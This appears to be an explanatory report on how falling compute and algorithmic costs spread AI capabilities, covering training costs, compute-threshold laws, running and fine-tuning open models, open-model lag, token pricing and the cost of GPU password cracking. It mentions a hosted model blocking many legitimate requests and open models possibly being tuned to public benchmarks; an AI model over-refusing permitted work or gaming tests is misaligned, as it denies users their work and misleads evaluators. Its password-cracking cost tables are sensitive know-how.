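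In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in maths and coding. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000 in a *Nature* paper. That covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model, mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and excludes the $5.6 million for V3 itself. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning, which OpenAI hid from o1's users anyway.

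Because DeepSeek released V3's parameters, a small group could afford to repeat the training that turned V3 into R1. Distilling R1, by training a smaller model on its answers, is even cheaper. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, it solved 47%.

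Individuals can now train a model like GPT-2 from scratch. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported in January 2026 that he had used his open-source project nanochat to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a collection of simple language tests. The training took three hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Assuming 40% utilisation, the nanochat run used about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what GPT-2 used. Over seven years, that is an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year, almost the same as in Patel and Han's experiments. Cheaper hardware accounts for the rest of the fall in price.

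The $73 excludes Karpathy's time and many trial runs, but others can copy his published code for free. The resulting model was seven years behind the frontier. It also relied partly on a larger model, since its training text, FineWeb-Edu, was selected by a filter built from Meta's Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational web pages were.

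## Why old capabilities get cheap while the frontier stays expensive

Between 2019 and 2026, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell almost 600-fold, while the cost of a frontier training run grew to hundreds of millions of dollars. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that the improvements that make old capabilities cheap also help the largest developers stay ahead.

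### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues describe training in two steps. Hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into a computing budget *b*, and training methods turn that budget into a model with performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*).

Because both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect), which helps the richest developers as much as anyone.

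Suppose models can find a certain kind of software flaw once their performance passes some level. The largest investor reaches that level first. A company with a moderate budget follows after further improvements, and eventually an individual can train such a model too. By then, the largest investor has a much better model, perhaps with abilities nobody else has seen. Dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first at a few very large developers. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before others catch up to assess the danger and prepare defences, partly with the leaders' better models. They admit that this may fail where attacking is much easier than defending. For example, even a very good protein predictor may not help find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

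The simplest form of the model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that actors use only models they train themselves. In reality, the leaders have widened their lead by increasing their spending much faster than others, keeping many of their methods secret, and sometimes designing their own chips.

Small actors gain the most from paying for access to a model or downloading one instead of training their own. Sophisticated criminals and states might also steal one. A developer can't take a model back once other people have copies of its parameters.

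### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

If performance per dollar rises by a factor of *h* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a*, the cost of training to a fixed level falls by a factor of *h* × *a* each year. A 100-fold fall takes

years = ln 100 ÷ ln(*h* × *a*).

With *h* = 1.49 and *a* = 3, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, so a 100-fold fall takes 3.1 years. The table shows what happens when one of these rates changes.

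| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Years to a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Central rates | 4.5-fold | 3.1 |
| Hardware at the low end of Epoch AI's range (1.36) | 4.1-fold | 3.3 |
| Hardware at the high end (1.66) | 5.0-fold | 2.9 |
| Hardware prices stand still | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Rents rise by 35% every year | 2.2-fold | 5.8 |
| Efficiency rises 1.57-fold, as in Patel and Han's small runs | 2.3-fold | 5.4 |
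| Efficiency rises 10-fold, Ho's recent guess | 15-fold | 1.7 |
| Better hardware only | 1.5-fold | 11.5 |

Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency matters far more than uncertainty about chips. Even if chip rents rose every year as steeply as they did in 2026, better algorithms would still make old capabilities cheaper.

Past cases suggest that costs fall slightly more slowly than the central estimate. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Karpathy's figures for GPT-2 imply 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, a 100-fold fall takes three and a half to five years.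 Costs may fall much faster for developers who learn from a stronger model. Scher's and Shah's forecasts for matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp imply a 13- to 20-fold fall in a single year.

The same formula gives roughly when each small actor could train a model as good as Grok 4, which cost about $490 million to train in mid-2025. At the central rates, a modest organisation with $100 million could have done so by about August 2026. A small group with $1 million would have to wait until 2029, and an individual with $10,000 until 2032. If costs fall only 2.5-fold a year, the dates become 2027, 2032 and 2037. Actors willing to download a model have a much shorter wait, since the best open-weight models are months behind the frontier.

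### How fast a fixed budget falls behind

Each year, a fixed budget buys 1.49 times as much computation, while the computation used in frontier training runs grows fivefold. The share of a frontier run that the budget can buy therefore shrinks about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), or 38-fold over three years. Better methods don't change this if everyone benefits from them equally. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives almost the same rate for the growth in frontier training costs, 3.5-fold a year.

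This estimate also depends on its inputs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 4- to 6-fold a year. Combined with its range for improvement in hardware prices, that gives a yearly loss of 2.4- to 4.4-fold. If hardware prices don't improve, the loss is fivefold. If they do, but a small developer's methods improve only 1.57-fold a year while the frontier's improve 3-fold, the loss is 6.4-fold.

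A good imitator could keep up with the frontier if its efficiency rose 10-fold a year while the frontier's rose 3-fold. With physical compute growing 1.49-fold a year for the imitator and 5-fold for the frontier, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year for both (10 × 1.49 ≈ 3 × 5).

Frontier training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. If the cost of the largest run rose 3.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $74 billion by the time a small group could match Grok 4. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on all its computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, which is little more than half the cost of that single run.

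Developers also can't keep making training runs longer. The length of frontier runs has increased 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Without longer runs, growth in frontier training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold a year, and the gap between that compute and what a fixed budget can buy would widen 2.4-fold a year. If frontier training compute grew only as fast as sales of new AI computing power, 2.5-fold a year, the gap would widen 1.7-fold a year. It would shrink only if frontier training compute grew by less than 49% a year.

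### When a lead in computation stops mattering

More computation helps little once a task is nearly solved. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger model can hardly improve on them. The application can also limit how useful better performance is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of voice control with a fixed list of commands, where better recognition of rare words is useless. As the leading developers approach these limits, everyone else catches up, though the leaders may still keep their customers through habit or by building the model into products people already use.

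Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns could close the gap more generally. They compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. For a language model with a good balance of size and data, they use the formula

*L* = 1,070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the effective compute and 1.7 is the error that no model can remove. Suppose both developers start at 10²⁰ FLOP and follow the central rates above. The gap between their losses grows to about 0.18 in the first three years, then shrinks to 0.07 after ten. By then, the richer developer uses about 180,000 times as much computation. The timing is quite uncertain, because with an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap keeps growing for about ten years.

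It isn't obvious what a difference of 0.07 in loss means for users. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. (The proof assumes that the growth has no persistent irregularities.)

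Two models that seem equally good on single tasks can perform very differently on long sequences of tasks. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that when errors are rare, halving them takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. By the formula, after ten years the fixed-budget model makes about 6.5 times as many errors as the frontier model. If the frontier model succeeds at 99.9% of tasks, the cheaper one succeeds at about 99.35%, a difference few people would notice in single answers. But if an agent has to complete 300 such tasks in a row, the frontier model finishes without a mistake 74% of the time and the cheaper one only 14%.

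Whether the frontier's lead matters therefore depends on the use. A cheap model may soon be good enough for people who check each short piece of work, but those who want a model to work unsupervised on the longest possible projects will keep paying for the best. Competition can also make a small lead valuable, as in financial trading, where the trader with the fastest program makes the profit.

The data so far don't show whether the gap between cheap models and the frontier is closing. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens were rapidly approaching the best scores on MMLU-Pro, but some convergence was bound to happen because scores can't exceed 100%. When they compared models by number of parameters instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

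Some capabilities never needed a large budget. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. At 40% utilisation, that is about 70 H100-hours, or $160 at the March 2026 contract rate. An individual could easily afford this, but would find it harder to gather the data or design the model. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons, so dangerous capabilities won't always appear first at the largest AI companies.

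### Who has the computing power

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of hardware and energy for frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. They expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 was ahead of that trend, which, starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, gives about $310 million for July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, a figure it gets from both rental prices and depreciation. A run costing about twice as much as Grok 4 would now be enough to confirm the forecast.

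The supply of AI chips is also growing quickly, though more slowly than frontier training. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. This figure measures new capacity, not all the chips in use. Leading developers can expand their computing power faster than the total supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably still belongs to or serves others, but the leading developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

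Individual data centres have grown even faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. At full capacity, it would need about ten seconds to do all the computation an individual can buy for $10,000, 17 minutes for a small group's $1 million, and a little over a day for a modest organisation's $100 million.

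Most of this hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving less than a fifth for the rest of the world.

Universities have far less computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to H100s. But universities can do more than many people assume. The paper estimated that four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The model's developers had used 64 GPUs for three days.

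Academics lack more than computing power. In a 2022 survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, respondents named talent more often than computing power as their main constraint. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered many kinds of AI research, most of which need much less computing power than training a large language model.

### Laws that count FLOP

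Some governments use training computation to decide which developers have extra duties. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵-FLOP threshold for systemic risk has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under that law, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a detailed safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach.

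Falling hardware costs bring more developers above these thresholds. At $2.35 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. If rental prices fell as fast as hardware costs have over the long run, a modest organisation could afford such a run in a little over a year. It would probably still avoid the heaviest duties under California's revenue test.

Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach a given capability with fewer FLOP. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency has risen threefold a year since then, matching a 10²⁵-FLOP model from 2023 would take only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in late 2026. That is far below the EU threshold and would cost around $300,000, which a small group could afford. DeepSeek-V3, which roughly matched GPT-4o, also stayed below the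 threshold.

A fixed compute threshold therefore can't track both a capability and the frontier. Lawmakers would have to lower it about threefold a year to follow a capability, but raise it fivefold a year to cover only frontier models. After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

Lennart Heim, who helped identify the access and performance effects, and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, outsiders can check the amount, and more computation on average makes models more capable and potentially more dangerous. Tests of a finished model are more informative, but they come later and cost more. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use the threshold to choose which models to examine, and to base any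 safety measures on the results. They also expect regulators to update the threshold.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that governing AI with compute thresholds is shortsighted and likely to fail. She points out that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, because smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. Better data, fine-tuning and extra compute at inference can all improve a model without much more training. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If governments use thresholds anyway, she would prefer that they be adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

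Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that computation is an imperfect proxy. Their case for using it is strongest for finding the few companies likely to develop new capabilities first. Hooker's criticism matters more for small actors, who mostly reproduce or download capabilities that already exist. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that people could carry out harmful campaigns with fairly modest amounts of computation by using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware. This is a problem for rules aimed at large training runs.

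The laws leave some room for adjustment. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users, and can also change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

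## Running and adapting released models on small budgets

Someone who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of training and the rules that depend on it. They still need hardware with enough memory to hold the parameters and enough speed to produce answers at a tolerable pace, and the memory is usually harder to afford.

### How much memory a model needs

The parameters of a model take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

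A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, twice what an RTX 5090 holds. At 4 bits it needs 16 GB and fits on one card. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, so running it requires renting a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total. That server costs about $28 an hour at the on-demand median of $3.53 per GPU-hour, so an individual with $10,000 could run it for about two weeks.

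Quantisation, the rounding that shortens the parameters, doesn't require retraining. The software takes a small group of parameters, spreads the 16 values that 4 bits can represent over the group's range, and replaces each parameter with the nearest value. If the values are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.31 becomes 0.3. The software also stores a scale factor for each group, as in NVFP4, so a 4-bit model takes up slightly more than half a byte per parameter (Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes). Coarser rounding saves more memory but tends to make the answers noticeably worse.

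The card has to hold more than the parameters. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recalculating them. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for this cache in a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) A 32-billion-parameter model, with 16.1 GiB of parameters, therefore needs 24.7 GiB. That fits on an RTX 5090, which has 29.8 GiB, but not on the older RTX 4090, which has 22.4 GiB. By the same estimate, the RTX 5090 can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, and the RTX 4090 up to about 27 billion. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, which expands the cache to 15 GiB and makes the 32-billion-parameter model too large for the RTX 5090 as well.

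Mixture-of-experts models need memory for all their parameters but read only some of them for each token, so they suit computers with a lot of fairly slow memory. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) describes running the 125-billion-parameter model of that name on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer. The smallest version he tried takes up 72.5 GB. Only 6 billion parameters are active for each token, so the computer reads about a twentieth as much data as it would for an ordinary model of the same size and can answer up to 20 times as fast.

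### Fine-tuning on a single card

Ordinary fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model. Besides each parameter, it stores a gradient and several running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 512 GB to fine-tune, as much as a trillion-parameter model needs to run.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each matrix *W*:

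*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds 26 million parameters. With a "rank" of 16, *B* has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they hold 164,000 parameters, or 0.6% as many. Only *B* and *A* need gradients, so a 4-bit copy of a 32-billion-parameter model and its additions need about 20 GB. Training also needs working memory, which depends on the length of the texts. With short texts, all of this can fit on an RTX 5090.

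The computation is cheap too. LoRA takes about 4 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6, because it doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen parameters. Three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 2.7 hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, which costs less than $10 at $3.53 an hour. Failed attempts add to the cost, and preparing 10,000 good examples usually costs much more than the computation. Businesses already adapt open models in similar ways. The finance companies Ramp and EY are tuning Nvidia's models for financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

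LoRA works best for teaching a style, a format or a narrow task. It is less suited to adding a lot of new knowledge, because its update can change each weight matrix in only a limited number of directions. Large gains in reasoning have needed bigger projects, such as the $294,000 run that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1.

### How far behind the frontier

The lag of open-weight models depends on what one measures and on what counts as catching up.

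| Models | Period | Measure | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 months |
| All open-weight | January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| All open-weight | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| All open-weight | 2026 | nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| All open-weight | 2026 | eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
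| Those that fit one gaming card | August 2025 | four measures | 6–12 months |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on many benchmarks into one score. For the first estimate, Epoch AI tracked the best score of any model and the best score of any open-weight model over time, and measured how many months apart the two reached each level. It counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126. The 90% range for the gap was 1.1 to 5.3 months.

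For 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each date and looked for the last day on which the frontier wasn't significantly ahead of it. The test was lenient, because the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of resampled benchmark results. This gave a lag of four months, which grows to six if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the frontier's. Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly larger than before, but the methods differ and the earlier range includes four months, so the change may not be real.

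*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest figure in the table. It compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters on 4 November, and 93 days a month later. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the lag measured at a release is always shorter than the average over time. The lag also depends on the index used. Raschka puts Llama 3.1-405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, while Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model.

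Some people expect the gap between open and closed models to close. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2026) divides recent history into three eras and finds that open models took half as long in each era as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 or 6 months in the current era of agents, depending on which closed model counts as the first. But three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the first model of an era is easier to match than the best one on the market.

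In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and forecast that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. It calculates that, in practice, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can.

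Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with frontier models on four measures. These models lagged by 6 to 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and on a combined index, but by 12 months on LM Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. A later result at first looked even better for small models. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). In early June, only two companies had any model above 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

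### Models tuned to the tests

The Qwen result may reflect the index more than the model. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The same model now scores 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. A harder index lowers every model's score, so the drop doesn't prove that Alibaba trained for the old tests, and Artificial Analysis still ranks the model among the leaders of its size. But buyers have reason to be suspicious when a 27-billion-parameter model nearly equals one 60 times its size.

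The comparison of public and private benchmarks is better evidence. For each benchmark, the lag is the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model passing it. Across about 110 such pairs, the lag is almost twice as long on tests whose questions aren't public. Developers can prepare for a public test without copying its answers by building many practice tasks that closely resemble it. Developers of open models probably do this more, because they have fewer paying customers to learn from and rely more on benchmark scores to get attention.

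Two problems could make the gap on private tests look too large. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a host's faulty setup can lower the scores. The developers of closed models have also had some access to at least two of the private tests. Still, other evidence also suggests that open models trail closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs and a similar lag on cyber tasks.

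Someone planning to use an open model for unfamiliar work should therefore expect it to perform like a closed model from eight to ten months earlier, not four. For a model that runs on a single GPU, a lag of a year or more seems a safer guess.

### Dependence on a few companies

The lag stays short only while companies keep releasing their best models. Alibaba kept its most capable models closed from January 2025 until it published the parameters of Qwen3.8-Max in 2026, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes. Meanwhile, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese companies took turns offering the best open model. Then in November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max only as a paid service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

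By Raschka's figures, the best open model from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, so the lag would nearly double at once if Chinese developers stopped releasing open models. It could then shrink again, since Nvidia, Reflection AI and the French company Mistral also release large models, but policy could interfere. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

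Users could keep running and fine-tuning the models they already had, but they couldn't easily build successors because the published files leave out much of how the models were trained. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

### What answers cost

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, but they also find that running the newest frontier models through benchmarks becomes 3 to 18 times as expensive each year.

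Users can benefit from low prices without owning hardware, because many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. Willison (2026) gives prices of $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 GB. The model would fit on four H100s, which rent for about $14 an hour on demand. To match the hosted price of output, someone renting them would have to generate about 52 million tokens an hour, or 14,500 a second. Only a service with many simultaneous users, or one very large automated job, needs that much output.

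A gaming card at home does little better. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 trillion bytes a second, so it can read the 17 GB of a 4-bit, 32-billion-parameter model about 100 times a second, which gives a single user at most 100 tokens a second. At that speed, electricity alone, at 9 cents an hour, costs about 25 cents per million tokens, nearly as much as hosted output from the far larger DeepSeek model. Batching would lower the cost. For most individuals, though, the reasons to run a model at home are privacy and control, since no company sees the prompts, refuses a request or withdraws the model.

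A task can be expensive even when the price per token is low. According to Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 27B costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, but a task in the index costs $3.53 and takes nearly 29 minutes on average. In total, the model used 9.87 billion input tokens and 128 million output tokens, presumably because an agent reprocesses its earlier work at every step. Even if all the input qualified for the 80% discount on repeated text, it would cost about $990, compared with $380 for the output. The model also reasons at great length, a complaint Willison (2026) makes in the title of *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*.

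### Longer reasoning and many attempts

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from using more computation for each answer. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Epoch AI has found that the average output length of reasoning models grows fivefold a year. If the price per token fell to a third in that year, an answer would still cost about 1.7 times as much.

A user can also run a model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

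1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 14 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 59 give a 95% chance. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise the correct answer, for example by running a program's tests or checking a proof by computer. Otherwise the user has to pick the most common answer, which fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

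When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts can make cheap models the better choice. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a 50,000-token answer costs $2. Ignoring input costs, $2 buys about 148 answers of that length from DeepSeek V4 Flash. If the expensive model succeeds 90% of the time, the cheap one needs a success rate of only about 1.5% per attempt to match it, assuming its attempts are independent. In practice, a model's attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the required rate is higher, and more attempts don't help with problems the model can never solve.

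The philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress through longer reasoning changes the economics of AI. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but someone has to pay for long reasoning every time the model does it. If new abilities depend mostly on longer reasoning, they will be expensive to use even after training is finished. Epoch AI has replied that this expense is temporary because the cost of reaching a given result keeps falling.

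The figures in *The Price of Progress* are compatible with both views, because the best results become more expensive while last year's results become cheaper. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two to three years. An individual could afford to try it a few times now and use it routinely later. But prices may fall more slowly if capacity runs short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

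### Buying access to a closed model

Customers of closed models usually get the newest capabilities on the day of release, without needing their own hardware. Prices are moderate and have been falling for some models. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison in December, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. Ignoring input costs, an individual's $10,000 would buy 250 million output tokens from Fable 5.2 or about 37 billion from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Many customers use both kinds of model and pay for the closed one only when the cheap one fails.

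The provider of a hosted model decides what its customers can do with it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than Fable 5.1 did, so some honest users still run into its safeguards. Anthropic also reserves the right to retire the model after 9 November 2027, while a downloaded model keeps working as long as its owner has a machine to run it.

Some capabilities aren't for sale to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and it costs the same. Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its checks and, through a security product, to some business customers. Developers also keep some models to themselves, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure understates the gap. A small actor who can't pass the checks has to wait for an open model that matches the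 restricted capability.

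## Attacks that are pure computation: passwords, hashes and encryption keys

Some attacks need no AI model, so developers can't limit them by withholding one. Cheaper computation helps an attacker most directly with guessing passwords. Websites usually store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from a good function's output. But someone who steals the hashes can hash one guess after another and look for a match. The website's limit on failed logins doesn't help, because the attacker checks the guesses on their own hardware.

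Trying a set of passwords costs

cost = number of guesses ÷ (guesses per second × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

### The price of a stolen password

A keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, possible eight-character passwords. The cost of trying them all depends mainly on the hash function. The speeds below are for one RTX 5090 gaming card. The first three come from Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* and the last from *Are Your Passwords in the Green?* (2026) by the security firm Hive Systems, which rented 16 of these cards at about 53 cents an hour each.

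| Hash function | Guesses per second | GPU-hours for all 95⁸ | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTLM (used by Windows) | 340 billion | 5.4 | $3 |
| MD5 | 220 billion | 8.4 | $4 |
| SHA-256 | 28 billion | 67 | $35 |
| bcrypt, work factor 10 | 8,700 | 213 million | $113 million |

On average, the attacker finds the password halfway through the search and pays half the cost of a full search. Hive Systems' headline figure of 132 years for its 16 cards looks much lower than the table implies because it assumes only 70 possible characters. With all 95, the same cards would need about 1,500 years.

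Each additional random character multiplies the cost of trying every password by 95. Against NTLM, an individual with $10,000 can try every nine-character password, a small group with $1 million can try every ten-character password, and a modest organisation with $100 million can try every eleven-character password. Trying every twelve-character password would cost about $230 million. Against bcrypt, the same budgets cover only five, six and seven characters.

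Someone who has stolen a million NTLM hashes can also compare each guess with all of them at once. Bcrypt prevents this by mixing a different random value, called a salt, into every password, so the attacker has to hash each guess again for each account.

This applies only to random passwords. When Hive Systems tried likely guesses first, a single card found an eight-character password hashed with bcrypt in about three seconds. The card could make only 26,000 guesses in that time, so the password must have been near the top of the list of guesses. The price of computation hardly matters for passwords that are reused or built from common words.

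### How fast guessing gets cheaper

Hive Systems reports that cracking times fall by a fifth to a quarter each year. Its estimate for the same password fell from 225 years in 2024 to 164 in 2025 and 132 in 2026. The latest drop doesn't show that guessing got cheaper, because the firm used sixteen RTX 5090s in 2026, up from twelve in 2025, and each card was about 7% slower. The earlier drop came from switching to the RTX 5090, which Hive Systems' figures imply is 37% faster than its predecessor. Specops puts the difference at about 65%.

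The fall in cost is clearer over a longer period. According to IBM's *The ‘Cracken’ in action*, the company's security testers used to pay $2,500–3,000 a month for 200 to 300 hours of cloud computing, or roughly $10 an hour. They then built their own machine with eight graphics cards, which made 334 billion NTLM guesses a second in 2017, according to Digitpatrox's *Is a $30,000 GPU Good at Password Cracking?*. One RTX 5090, rented for 53 cents an hour, now makes as many guesses. The hourly price has fallen roughly 20-fold in about a decade, though part of the fall comes from renting on cheaper marketplaces instead of large clouds.

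Chips built for AI have contributed little to password cracking. Hashing passwords takes ordinary 32-bit integer arithmetic, which the chips' matrix units can't speed up. Nvidia's H200 is slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card, on all five hash functions in Specops' figures. A dollar buys 14 to 24 times as many guesses on the RTX 5090 as on the H200, which rented for $6.53 an hour in November.

### The defender's reply

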